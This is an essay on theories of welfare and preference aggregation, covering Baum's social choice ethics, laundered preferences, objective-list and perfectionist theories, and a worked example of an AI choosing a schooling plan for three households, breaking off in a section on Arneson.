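# Objective Standards of Welfare and the Aggregation of Preferences: What Should an AI Serving Many People Optimise?

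## What must be decided before welfare can be maximised?

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what it consists in, and economists have tried to measure it so that they can advise governments on which policies make people better off. Social choice theory studies how the views of a group's members can be combined into a group decision. Designers of artificial intelligence face the problems of all three fields, because a system that acts for many people has to rank outcomes that suit some of them better than others.

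Maximising welfare requires at least four decisions first: whose welfare counts, what welfare consists in, how to measure each person's welfare, and how to combine the results for different people into one ranking. Two systems could both follow the instruction to maximise welfare and do opposite things because their designers had made one of these decisions differently.

Welfare is always value for somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, without being good for the giver. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, also separates welfare from its causes. Advice to marry, exercise and stay in touch with friends concerns what tends to make a life go well, while the philosopher wants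 to know what is good for a person in itself, apart from any effects. A planner who mistakes a usual cause of welfare, such as income, for welfare itself will keep supplying that cause after it has stopped doing anyone any good.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) examines proposals to build AI that acts on the combined ethical views of society. One is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligent machine should work out what people would want if they were as smart as it is. Another is "bottom-up" ethics, in which a machine learns its values from the people it deals with. Baum objects to both on the grounds that society has no single combined view for a machine to discover. The view a machine arrives at depends on three choices its designers make: standing (who belongs to the group),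 measurement (how to obtain each member's values) and aggregation (how to combine those values into one view).

An election and a market could give quite different answers for the same population, because they measure and combine people's values differently. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes an election as giving standing to eligible voters, measuring their values by their ballots and combining the ballots by a rule such as first-past-the-post. A market measures values by what people buy and gives more weight to the rich.

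Designers can easily decide who has standing by accident. Suppose a self-driving car learns how fast to go from the people who ride in it. Its designers have given standing only to the occupants, although everyone else has to live with the extra pollution from faster driving. Children are a harder case. About a quarter of living people are under 15, and they can't vote in elections. Baum thinks excluding children may not matter hugely as long as parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. He worries more about future generations, because a process limited to people now alive will give them weight only to the extent that living people care about them.

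Measurement would be simple if people had one consistent set of values. Baum cites a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue of 41 studies of how steeply people discount future gains and losses. The estimates ran from minus 6 per cent a year, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Some of that spread reflects the different goods studied, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from the studies' procedures. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car designed to copy her driving will speed, while one designed to follow her stated view of how she ought to drive will save energy. Both methods are technically easy and both have some claim to reflect her real view, so a designer who picks one is taking a position on how she should drive.

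Aggregation can go wrong even when the first two choices are settled. Suppose one person ranks three options x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so majority voting produces a cycle, a problem known since 1785 as Condorcet's paradox. Counting how strongly each person feels can break the cycle, but this requires measuring strength of feeling and comparing it between people, which is much more demanding than asking for a ranking. The choice of aggregation rule therefore affects what the designer has to measure.

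Designers can also adopt a rule for combining preferences without noticing. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, so those who talked to it most had the most influence. A vocal minority taught it vulgarities that many other people did not want. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik write that methods for fitting an AI's goals to human values tend to combine different people's values "implicitly or indirectly".

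Seth Baum argues that designers cannot leave all these decisions to the machine, because any process for settling who counts already needs an answer to that question. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. The argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out later revision. Those electorates did enlarge themselves, and an AI's decision process could in principle revise its own membership in the same way. Designers must still choose the first version, however, and that choice determines which revisions are likely. Baum concludes that relying on society's views at most reduces how far designers impose their own.

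Baum's three choices concern people's ethical views, not their welfare. A person's ethical views cover much more than her own life, and she may care little about what is good for her. For that reason, Baum does not class an AI that serves people's interests, meaning what is good for them, as social choice at all. Standing also means something different for welfare, because a newborn baby has no ethical views to measure but its life can go well or badly. So a designer who wants to maximise welfare has to say what welfare is before measuring it.

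### What welfare might consist in

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into the three groups that Derek Parfit distinguished in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) still uses this division. Perfectionism needs a separate definition.

Hedonism holds that a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. On this view, friendship and knowledge matter only so far as they bring pleasure or prevent pain.

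According to preference theory, also called desire theory, welfare consists in getting what one wants. Heathwood explains that a desire is satisfied when the thing desired actually comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied, and that any pleasant feeling that follows is a further good only if the person wants that too.

According to an objective-list theory, several things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. The list may also include pleasure and autonomy. The theory is "objective" in that her attitudes do not determine what is on the list.

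Perfectionism holds that a good life develops and exercises characteristic human capacities. If reasoning is part of human nature, then knowledge is good for people because acquiring it perfects that nature. Philosophers also use the word for an ideal of the excellent life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) points out that this ideal may require someone to sacrifice some of her own well-being.

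A theory of welfare has to explain which things are good for people and why. Perfectionism is mainly an account of why, so it overlaps with objective-list theories. For example, a developmental standard judges a life by how far a person's capacities have grown and how far she exercises them. A perfectionist could adopt this standard as her whole account of welfare, while an objective-list theorist could include it as one entry among several. The philosopher George Sher, for instance, includes the development of abilities on his list. Both theorists would score a child the same way on this standard, but for different reasons.

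### Welfare as a function of a life and a preference

*Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) uses a notation that can express all of these theories. A person's situation is a bundle of attributes, *a*, which might include her income, health, leisure and state of mind. Her preference, *R*, ranks possible bundles, so "*a R a\**" means that she likes *a* at least as much as *a\**. A welfare measure, *w*, assigns a number, *w*(*a*, *R*), to each combination of bundle and preference. An outcome that affects three people thus becomes a list of three numbers, and a social welfare function is a rule for ranking such lists.

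The reason for including *R* is that bundles alone may not settle who is better off. Muriel, in Adler and Decancq's example, prefers *a* to *a\** and Nate prefers *a\** to *a*. Anyone who wants to respect both preferences has to say that *a* is the better bundle for Muriel and the worse one for Nate. (Adler and Decancq take *R* to be a laundered preference, one that somebody has already corrected for false beliefs, inconsistency and perhaps malice.)

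What makes a measure preference-based, in their terms, is the Deference Principle:

For all bundles *a* and *a\** and every preference *R*, *w*(*a*, *R*) ≥ *w*(*a\**, *R*) if and only if *a R a\**.

In words, for a fixed preference, *w* must rank a person's possible situations exactly as she does. Adler and Decancq accept this principle on grounds of autonomy. If Philippe prefers his present situation to the one a policy would bring, but the planner scores the policy's outcome higher, the planner has replaced his judgement of what makes his life go well with her own. Adler and Decancq acknowledge that philosophers contest this.

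Deference to a person's preferences fixes the order of her options but doesn't determine the size of the gaps between their scores. If she ranks three bundles from best to worst, scores of 9, 7 and 5 respect that ranking, and so do scores of 9, 8 and 1. The gaps matter a great deal when her scores are added to other people's.

An objective standard violates the Deference Principle. In the simplest kind, preferences make no difference to welfare: *w*(*a*, *R*) = *w*(*a*, *R\**) for any two preferences *R* and *R\**, so two people with the same bundle are equally well off regardless of what either thinks of it. In other objective theories, preferences matter to some extent. If a theory lists accomplishment as a good, a state of affairs may count as a person's accomplishment only if she wanted it. But she can still be better off, on such a theory, with a bundle she likes less, which violates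 the principle. Bentham's hedonism also violates it, because on his view pleasure raises a person's welfare even if she would rather have something else. Adler and Decancq accordingly treat hedonism as an objective theory with only pleasure and pain on its list.

Someone who does not defer to people's own preferences needs another way to put numbers on their welfare. Adler and Decancq know of no ready-made theory of how much each item on an objective list should weigh. Applied work mostly uses weighted averages, as the United Nations does in its Human Development Index. Adler and Decancq suggest another method, in which the evaluator applies her own ranking of bundles to everybody. The measure then still defers to a preference, but it is the evaluator's. Any index of what is good for people may likewise reflect the preferences of whoever chose its weights.

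### Three households and three school plans

The following example, which uses invented scores, involves all four decisions. An AI must choose a single schooling plan for three households. The options are A (short schooling), B (mixed) and C (full). The AI has two sets of scores. The first records how much each household likes each plan, and the second is an index of how far that household's children would develop under it.

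| Plan | Preference: household 1 | Preference: household 2 | Preference: household 3 | Development: household 1 | Development: household 2 | Development: household 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 9 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B (mixed) | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C (full) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

In the notation above, *a* is what a plan brings about for a household and *R* is that household's ranking of the possibilities. Household 1 prefers A to C, so any measure that satisfies the Deference Principle must score A higher for that household. The development index violates the principle because it gives A a 3 and C an 8. For household 3, the index happens to order the plans as the household does, but it still isn't deferential, because the scores would be 4, 5 and 6 even if the household had the reverse ranking.

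The table assumes that a household is one party with one preference, but a household is several people, and the parents probably spoke for all of them. The development scores describe only the children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have begun to discuss whether a group can have a welfare of its own, and that some think children need a different theory of welfare from adults. Baum's idea that parents can stand in for their children is harder to defend here, because the two sets of scores differ most in the households where the parents may want the least schooling.

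Another assumption is that scores can be compared between households, so that a preference score of 5 stands for the same level of welfare in household 1 as in household 3, and likewise for development scores. Without some such assumption, it would make no sense to add the scores, multiply them or look for the lowest. The assumption doesn't extend to comparisons between the two sets, so a preference score of 5 need not equal a development score of 5.

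Which plan should the AI choose? Does the answer depend more on which set of scores it treats as the households' welfare, or on how it combines the three numbers in each row?

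## What is wrong with giving people what they prefer?

An AI that scored the three school plans by each household's own ranking would follow the dominant view among economists. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, called the principle behind this view preference autonomy. It holds that in deciding what is good for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Earlier, in 1920, Arthur Pigou had held that welfare consists of states of mind, which he proposed to measure through people's desires. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes how later economists dropped the states of mind and treated getting what one prefers as welfare itself.

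Two common arguments for following preferences support only Pigou's view. The first is that people know their own tastes and circumstances far better than an official can. The second is that officials make mistakes and have their own interests, so it is dangerous to let them overrule everybody else. Both are good reasons for a planner to follow preferences, but they could be sound even if welfare consisted entirely of pleasure and each person were the best judge of how to get it.

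Adler and Decancq base their Deference Principle on autonomy, but this argument has a similar gap, because a person can have the right to make a choice that leaves her worse off. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026), a study of the philosopher Richard Arneson, reports his distinction between having the right to run one's own life and running it well.

Peter Railton argued that whatever is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Heathwood gives the example of a man who finds intellectual work completely hollow and is happy doing carpentry for a living and playing softball after work. It is hard to believe that his life would go better if he went through the motions of studying organic chemistry. The example makes a strong case that what is good for a person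 has to appeal to her in some way. It doesn't follow that everything she wants is good for her, and Railton's condition that she be rational and aware already allows for correcting some of her wants.

### Cases in which getting what one wants seems to do no good

The simplest problem is that people's preferences can rest on false beliefs. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, imagines being thirsty and wanting to drink from a river he doesn't know is polluted. Drinking would give him what he wants but make him ill.

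People can also adapt their preferences to what they are able to get. Jon Elster's essay "Sour grapes", in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because they were out of reach, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. But if his welfare consists in getting what he wants, keeping them from him does him no harm.

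Amartya Sen saw the same process in landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives, who may have learned to "keep their desires in line with their respective predicaments". He also pointed to a health survey near Calcutta after the Bengal famine of 1943, in which widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. They did not think their conditions were unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise.

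Some desires concern things too remote from a person's life to make any obvious difference to it. In Derek Parfit's example, he meets a stranger on a train who seems to have a fatal disease, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. On the simplest preference theory, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better.

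The view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers also has trouble accounting for self-sacrifice. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) discusses Mark Overvold's case of a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college, but whose only real asset is a life insurance policy. He makes his suicide look like an accident, and his sons go on to do well. He knew that he would otherwise have had a long and fairly satisfying life. If the life he prefers is the best one for him, he has sacrificed nothing. Overvold thought the problem was general, because self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and against the person's own interests. If her interests are whatever she prefers when informed, no act can meet all three conditions.

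John Rawls imagined a talented man whose only aim is to count blades of grass in park squares and lawns. If he can count grass all day, preference theory implies that his life is going very well. Malicious desires raise a similar worry, since the theory also implies that life is going well for a terrorist who wants nothing more than to see children suffer, and who succeeds.

### Laundering preferences

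Philosophers usually respond by laundering, or correcting, preferences before counting them. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, an essay from 1986, discusses perverse preferences. Anyone who judges outcomes only by how much satisfaction they contain cannot distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging his sadism.

Full-information theories count what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. Henry Sidgwick formulated a theory of this kind without accepting it, and Rawls built on his work. Richard Brandt's version counts the desires she would have after full exposure to the available information, held firmly and vividly in mind. Vividness matters because a smoker can know the statistics on lung cancer without appreciating what having it would be like. The facts must also be non-evaluative. If they included "knowledge is good for you", the theory would already assume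 an answer to what is good.

Overvold proposed a different filter. He counted only desires for things that cannot be the case at a time when the person does not exist. The stranger could recover after Parfit's death, so Parfit's wish for his recovery does not count.

Harsanyi filtered preferences in two ways. He counted only a person's "true" preferences, meaning those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He then excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social total. He defended this approach in an essay that Sen and Williams included in their collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond*.

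Applied to the cases above, the three kinds of filter give these results:

| Desire | Full information | Overvold's filter | Exclusion of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To drink from the polluted river | Removes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Adapted to deprivation | Sometimes removes it | Usually leaves it | Leaves it |
| That the stranger recover | Leaves it | Removes it | Leaves it |
| That the sons go to college | Leaves it | Removes it | Leaves it |
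| To count blades of grass | Probably leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| To make others suffer | Sometimes removes it | Leaves it if he wants to cause the suffering himself | Removes it |

Requiring preferences to be fully informed does not help with the father or Parfit, because neither man's desire rests on a mistake. The case of the grass counter is more disputed. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* treats it as one of false belief, which seems wrong, because he could know everything about grass and about the other lives open to him and still prefer counting. Rawls accepted that counting grass would then be good for such a man. Heathwood doubts that vivid information must always remove even a desire to torture kittens. Theorists who expect it to may be assuming, without noticing, that their procedure removes desires for things it is not good to get. Heathwood's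 earlier survey suspects them of being "closet objective list theorists".

Overvold's filter removes too much. When the Red Sox won the World Series, their fans got what they most wanted, and it would be odd to deny that this was good for them. The filter excludes their desire because the team could have won without them. In the school example, the parents' preferences are largely about their children, so the filter could discard most of the preferences the AI had collected. The filter may also remove too little. It excludes the father's desire that his sons go to college, but keeps his desire to give up his life for them, because he has to exist to do that.

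### Would an informed self share my good?

James Griffin used the example of caviar to raise a problem for full-information theories. Suppose he would want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but he currently dislikes it. Giving him some now does not benefit him, because he would get nothing out of it without learning to appreciate it. The theory implies that it does benefit him. The theory has therefore lost its connection to what engages the actual person, and that connection was the reason for preferring it to an objective list.

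Railton's solution was to look at what the informed self would want for the actual self. An informed Griffin might want caviar for himself but not for the actual Griffin, who dislikes it. But Heathwood points out that an informed self might despise his ignorant actual self and wish him ill. Arneson suggested stipulating that the informed self's only aim is to advance the actual self's well-being. That makes the definition circular, because it defines what is good for a person as whatever someone who wanted what is good for her would want her to have.

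A single informed self may also not be able to know enough. David Sobel argued that some ways of life can be appreciated only by living them, and that living one may require not knowing the others. An Amish farmer's life might be an example, if part of its character comes from ignorance of the alternatives. An informed self who has vividly experienced every option can't also know what it is like to have experienced only one.

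Griffin's own answer was that an informed desire counts only if the person actually has it when she gets the thing. This handles the caviar case but causes a problem when people's desires have adapted to what they can get. A woman may have stopped wanting an education because she could never have had one. If she would want it when fully informed, an ordinary full-information theory implies that it would be good for her. Under Griffin's condition, it does her no good until she wants it. He could reply that a planner should inform her first and then offer the schooling, which seems right where informing her is possible.

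Information was evidently enough to change what Nussbaum's women wanted. Arneson at first hoped that clear thinking and full information would restore the ambitions of oppressed people. He then conceded that injustice might damage someone so badly that she would still wholeheartedly endorse her narrow desires after ideal deliberation. This concession helped move him towards an objective theory. Nobody knows how common such cases are, because nobody can give a person full information and see what she wants. A planner has to guess, and one who already thinks education is good for everyone will tend to guess that a woman would want it if she were fully informed.

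### Does excluding malice import another standard?

Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences is hard to reconcile with preference autonomy. If a person's own wants are the only test of what is good for him, cruelty is good for a sadist who wants it. Harsanyi excluded these preferences on moral grounds. He thought our duty to promote other people's interests comes from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite.

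That is clearly a standard, and it isn't one of the sadist's preferences, but it need not be a standard of welfare. Suppose that 1,000 spectators would each gain one unit of welfare from watching a cruelty, and the victim would lose 500. Adding up everyone's welfare gives a net gain of 500, while Harsanyi's method ignores the spectators' gains and gives a loss of 500. He can admit that the spectators gain, but then his total is not the sum of people's welfare, and a designer who adopts it is maximising something narrower.

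Adler and Decancq allow for a different procedure, in which the launderer corrects sadism in the preference that determines the sadist's own welfare score. His score then no longer rises when his sadistic wishes are fulfilled. This implies that fulfilling them does not make him better off, a claim that needs more defence than Harsanyi's.

Excluding every preference about other people would avoid having to judge which ones are malicious. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) discusses altruistic and antisocial preferences together when he considers which preferences to launder. But a rule that excluded both would, like Overvold's filter, ignore the parents' wishes for their children.

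### Can a preference theory do without laundering?

Heathwood argues that most of these cases are no objection to counting people's actual desires. On the simple theory he defends, the welfare in a life is the total intensity of the person's satisfied desires minus the total intensity of her frustrated ones. Only desires for things for their own sake count, and the person must still want the thing when she gets it.

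Suppose that his thirst in the river case has an intensity of 5 and that the illness would frustrate later desires with a combined intensity of 20. Drinking then yields 5 − 20 = −15, and going thirsty yields −5, so the theory implies that he should not drink. It also implies, and Heathwood accepts, that quenching his thirst is good for him in itself. If he died a few minutes later either way, before the illness began, the life in which he drank would be slightly better. Murphy (1999) also questions the consensus that desire theories must appeal to what people would want under hypothetical conditions.

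*Desires Based on False Beliefs* (2010) suggests, as another reply, that ordinary desires of this kind are conditional. Someone may want to drink the water only if it is safe, so drinking polluted water would not give him what he wants. If he wants to drink it regardless, the fact that he would lose the desire if he knew more is no reason to ignore it. This seems right about most cases of thirst, but it works less well when the person has never thought about the condition.

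Summing desires also allows for self-sacrifice. The father prefers the life in which he dies, but the longer life would have contained decades of satisfied desires, so Heathwood can conclude that the father gave up something of great value. However, this theory violates the Deference Principle, because it ranks the longer life higher even though the father is fully informed and prefers the shorter one. So even a theory that bases welfare entirely on a person's desires can contradict her considered view of which life is better for her. A designer who wants to defer to preferences must decide whether to follow people's rankings of lives or add up the satisfied desires within each life.

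Another of Parfit's examples is a problem for adding up satisfactions. He offers to inject someone with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure, and to supply a fresh dose every morning when the craving comes. Each dose satisfies a strong desire, so the total rises, but few people would accept the offer. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, responds by separating two senses of "want". A person wants something in the behavioural sense if she is disposed to try to get it, and in the other sense if she is genuinely attracted to it. On his view, only genuine attraction counts towards welfare, and the addict need not find the drug attractive at all.

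The same distinction explains smaller sacrifices. Two friends badly want the last slice of pizza, and one lets the other have it because he thinks it is the right thing to do. He never regrets it, so in the behavioural sense he got what he most wanted. But he was attracted to the pizza, and he is a little worse off without it. If he had been delighted to see his friend eat it, he might have been better off giving it away. The distinction therefore allows parents to benefit when their children do well, which would be impossible if altruistic desires never counted towards welfare. It also makes welfare harder to measure, since people's choices reveal only what they want in the behavioural sense.

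Heathwood accepts that the grass counter is well off. He grants that the man's life lacks achievement and excellence, which people also care about, but argues that refusing to let him count would harm him. *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* similarly proposes that a desire bears on welfare exactly when something about its object appeals to the person. Heathwood also accepts that the terrorist is well off. He argues that the terrorist's success is maddening partly because a terrible person is doing well, and that a theory on which he was doing badly could not explain that reaction. This reply is persuasive about the terrorist, but the grass counter is a harder case because the two sides disagree about whether wasting great talent is bad for the man himself.

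In 2005, Heathwood took the case of remote desires most seriously and thought it probably refuted the simple theory. One remedy is to count a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that she got what she wanted. Parfit then gains nothing from the stranger's recovery unless he hears about it. But on this view a husband's secret affair does not harm his wife as long as it never affects her experience, and many people find that hard to accept.

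Adaptation may be the most serious problem left. Heathwood concedes that the desire theory may be unable to explain what is unfortunate about someone who has trained herself to want only what she can get. His method of summing offers a partial answer, because it lets a planner compare her present life with the one she would lead if she had more options, counting the desires she would have in each. If schooling gave her stronger and more lasting interests that she could satisfy, the life with schooling might score higher even though she doesn't want schooling now. But if she would find the new desires hard to satisfy, the theory implies that it is better to leave her as she is.

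### Where laundering ends

Without some limit on laundering, the Deference Principle rules nothing out. An objective-list theorist could define everyone's laundered preference as the ranking on her own list. Her welfare measure would then satisfy the principle, even though what people actually wanted could not affect it.

One way to test whether laundering preferences imposes an objective standard is to vary the preferences that go in. A procedure that guarantees the same ranking whatever people wanted at first is an objective standard, but if two people who want different things could still do so after laundering, the result depends at least partly on them. Many procedures fall in between. For example, a welfare measure that excludes only sadistic desires applies an objective standard to cruelty and otherwise follows people's preferences.

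Household 1 in the school example preferred short schooling to full schooling. If the parents mistakenly believe that full schooling would not help their children find work, an AI can use facts alone to correct the error or estimate what they would prefer without it. But the parents might know what full schooling would do for their children, have thought about it vividly and consistently, and still prefer short schooling. If the AI then raises the score of full schooling on the grounds that no sensible parent could prefer less of it, it is using the development index and calling the result the household's preference. Full schooling may still be better for the household, but the argument would have to be that development is good for people whether or not they want it.

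## What do objective-list and perfectionist theories say is good for us?

Objective-list theorists make that argument openly. On their view, parents could know exactly what full schooling would do and still misjudge how much it would benefit their family. The theorists then have to say which things are good for people regardless of what people want.

John Finnis gave one of the best-known lists in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), as part of a theory of law. Parfit offered only examples in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), and Fletcher proposed his own list in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013). Martha Nussbaum's list, from *Women and Human Development* (2000), has a more political purpose. It consists of capabilities, or real opportunities, that she thinks every government should guarantee its citizens up to a minimum level.

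| List | What is on it |
|---|---|
| Finnis | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion |
| Parfit (examples) | Moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, awareness of true beauty |
| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |
| Nussbaum (capabilities) | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; control over one's environment |

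Parfit also gave examples of things that are bad for people, such as being deceived, being deprived of liberty, and taking aesthetic pleasure in something ugly. Fletcher covers only what is good for people and describes the result as half a theory.

The lists overlap a good deal, but Fletcher and *The Elements of Well-Being* include pleasure, while Parfit's examples do not. Fletcher leaves out knowledge. He suggests that when knowledge seems to benefit someone, the benefit may really come from achieving her intellectual aims, so a separate entry would count it twice. *The Elements of Well-Being* does include knowledge, along with friendship, achievement and autonomy. Only Parfit's examples include the development of abilities as such. The general claim that some things are good for people whatever they want is therefore not enough to support the development index in the school example.

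### Listing goods and explaining them

Fletcher separates the question of which things are good for people from the question of why they are good. An objective-list theory is like the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions. Preference theory is more like the divine-command theory, which explains what makes an action wrong and so is not a rival list. According to preference theory, things are good for a person because she wants them, so which things are good for her depends on what she wants.

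Two theories can therefore agree on everything that is good or bad for us and still disagree about why. Most people don't want to be deceived. According to a preference theory, as Parfit points out, deception is bad for them because they don't want it, whereas an objective-list theorist holds that they don't want it because it is bad for them.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner objected that a bare list is not yet a theory of welfare, since the real dispute is about what makes something good for a person. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* reports Arneson's reply that the items have a different status in preference theories and objective-list theories. A preference theorist must remove an item if people in the right conditions stop caring about it, but an objective-list theorist need not. This reply shows how the theories differ but doesn't explain why anything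 is on the list.

### Is the list arbitrary?

If a list doesn't explain why its items are good for us, it can look like a collection of things its author happens to admire. Fletcher replies that every theory has to stop explaining somewhere. Hedonists have no informative account of why pleasure is good for people, and preference theorists have no such account of why it is good for people to get what they want.

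He also describes how to test a list. Suppose two people have identical lives, except that one has more freedom. If she seems better off, freedom may belong on the list. Items already on the list can be tested in the same way. If two lives differ only in how much friendship they contain and seem equally good, friendship may have to be removed. Fletcher admits that the results are not conclusive, because an extra good may seem valuable only for its effects. The tests also depend on the judgement of whoever runs them, so they are better at finding gaps in a list than at revealing its author's prejudices.

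*The Desirability of the Good* (2025) tries to give objective-list theory the explanation it lacks. Things belong on the list because they are desirable, which requires five conditions:

- Most people want the thing most of the time.
- Most people who get it are glad to have it, even if they hadn't wanted it.
- The satisfaction it gives lasts.
- People who have it without noticing the benefit can learn to appreciate it.
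- People miss it badly when they lose it, even if they took little notice of it before.

Health passes the essay's test because people feel its loss so sharply, even though they rarely think about it while they are healthy. Revenge fails because the satisfaction soon fades. The essay finds that friendship, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience and autonomy also pass. It doubts that pleasure passes, and it excludes virtue because virtue too often goes unrewarded.

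This test is useful, but it doesn't do everything the essay claims for it. The essay says that people's desires are only evidence of a thing's value and do not create it. However, it also says that a thing is desirable if and only if it meets all five conditions, and that being desirable is what makes it good. If both claims are true, most people's reactions largely determine what is good for everybody, including people who react differently. The essay also accepts stamp collecting as an achievement but not counting blades of grass, on the grounds that a goal needs a recognisable place in human life. None of the five conditions includes that requirement.

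### Perfectionism and human nature

Perfectionists use human nature to explain why certain things are good. Finnis is not a perfectionist in this sense, because he denies that he infers his list of goods from facts about human nature. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) is the most detailed attempt to derive a list of goods from human nature, though he offered his theory as an account of the good human life and not specifically of welfare.

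Under perfectionism, what is good for us depends on which properties count as human nature. Hurka counts only the essential properties that humans have as living things. A property is essential to humans if nothing could lack it and still be human. Occupying space meets that condition, but Hurka doesn't count it because stones occupy space too. Bernard Williams raised a problem for the alternative of counting whatever distinguishes humans from other animals, which is that humans also stand out for despoiling their environment and killing things for fun. Reasoning would also hardly lose its value if dolphins turned out to do it. Hurka's account excludes killing for fun, since a person incapable of it would still be human.

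This leaves, in his view, a certain kind of body and a certain kind of mind. Humans essentially have bodies that breathe, digest and move, and developing these powers gives physical perfection, which athletes have to a high degree. Humans are also essentially rational, because they can form beliefs and intentions that reach far beyond their immediate surroundings and fit together into larger structures. Developing the capacity for belief leads to knowledge, and developing the capacity for intention leads to achievement.

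Hurka's account also ranks kinds of knowledge and achievement. A scientific law that explains many other facts is worth more than an isolated fact, and a long project that organises many smaller aims is worth more than one simple aim. Perfectionists can therefore explain, as preference theorists cannot, why the counting done by Rawls's grass counter has little worth. The number of blades in a lawn explains almost nothing else, and the counting serves no larger plan.

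Some pointless capacities are harder to exclude. Digestion satisfies Hurka's definition of human nature, but few people would think unusually efficient digestion makes a life better in itself. Bad uses of good capacities are less of a problem, because a perfectionist can admit that a successful fraudster's excellent planning develops his nature while condemning the fraud on moral grounds. Hurka's method raises a deeper worry. He rejects some definitions of human nature partly because they would give value to worthless properties. That is a sensible way to choose a definition, but it means the derivation relies on earlier judgements about what is valuable and cannot be their only support.

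Richard Kraut starts instead from living things in general. In *What Is Good and Why* (2007), he defends a theory he calls developmentalism, on which a living thing flourishes by developing and exercising its powers. A tree flourishes when it grows and functions without hindrance, and drought is bad for it although it wants nothing. Human beings have more powers, including thinking, feeling, perceiving and living with others. A person flourishes when she develops these powers and enjoys exercising them. The theory is most convincing about small children, since never being able to speak is bad for an infant even though she has no opinion on whether to learn.

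Kraut differs from Hurka in requiring enjoyment. Pleasure has no place of its own in Hurka's derivation, so a miserable scholar may do as well as a happy one. On Kraut's view, a scholar who hates every minute of her work is not flourishing in it. Requiring enjoyment doesn't solve the problem of bad capacities, because people also have a natural power to humiliate each other, and some enjoy using it. A developmentalist can reply that cruelty stunts sympathy and affection. It often does, but some people are cruel to strangers and still loving at home.

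### A contented person with undeveloped capacities

Suppose Clara has a gift for languages and was offered a free university place. She turned it down and now works part-time in a garden centre and spends most evenings watching television with friends. She knows what she is missing, doesn't want it and is content. A preference theory implies that her life is going well, and so does hedonism if her days are pleasant enough.

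Objective theories differ on how good Clara's life is for her. She does well on Fletcher's list, since she has happiness, pleasure, friendship and self-respect and falls short mainly in achievement. Finnis thinks that none of his basic goods ranks above the rest and that nobody can pursue them all equally, so he could regard her life as one reasonable selection. Nussbaum's list concerns opportunities, and Clara had the opportunity to study. Parfit's examples imply that she lacks something, but he gives no weights to show how much.

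Perfectionists judge her life more harshly. For Hurka, her contentment does not make up at all for the knowledge and achievement she lacks. Kraut's theory implies that she benefits from the social powers she enjoys using, but would flourish more if she also came to enjoy using her mind. He would need to explain which undeveloped powers count against her, because someone who spends years learning languages has less time for the violin. The most plausible answer is that neglecting a whole kind of power, such as thinking, is worse than neglecting one skill.

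A different woman might be just as content because she never learned to read and doesn't know what she is missing. Nussbaum and the perfectionists can say that she is deprived. Fletcher's list makes this harder to say, because she may have friends, self-respect and plenty of happiness. So a theorist who abandons preferences because they adapt to deprivation needs a list that includes something a contented person can still lack.

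### Why Arneson gave up preferences

Adaptive preferences were one reason Arneson changed his mind about welfare. In 1989, he had defined a person's welfare as the satisfaction of her preferences, weighted by their importance to her. He counted only the self-interested preferences she would hold after careful deliberation.

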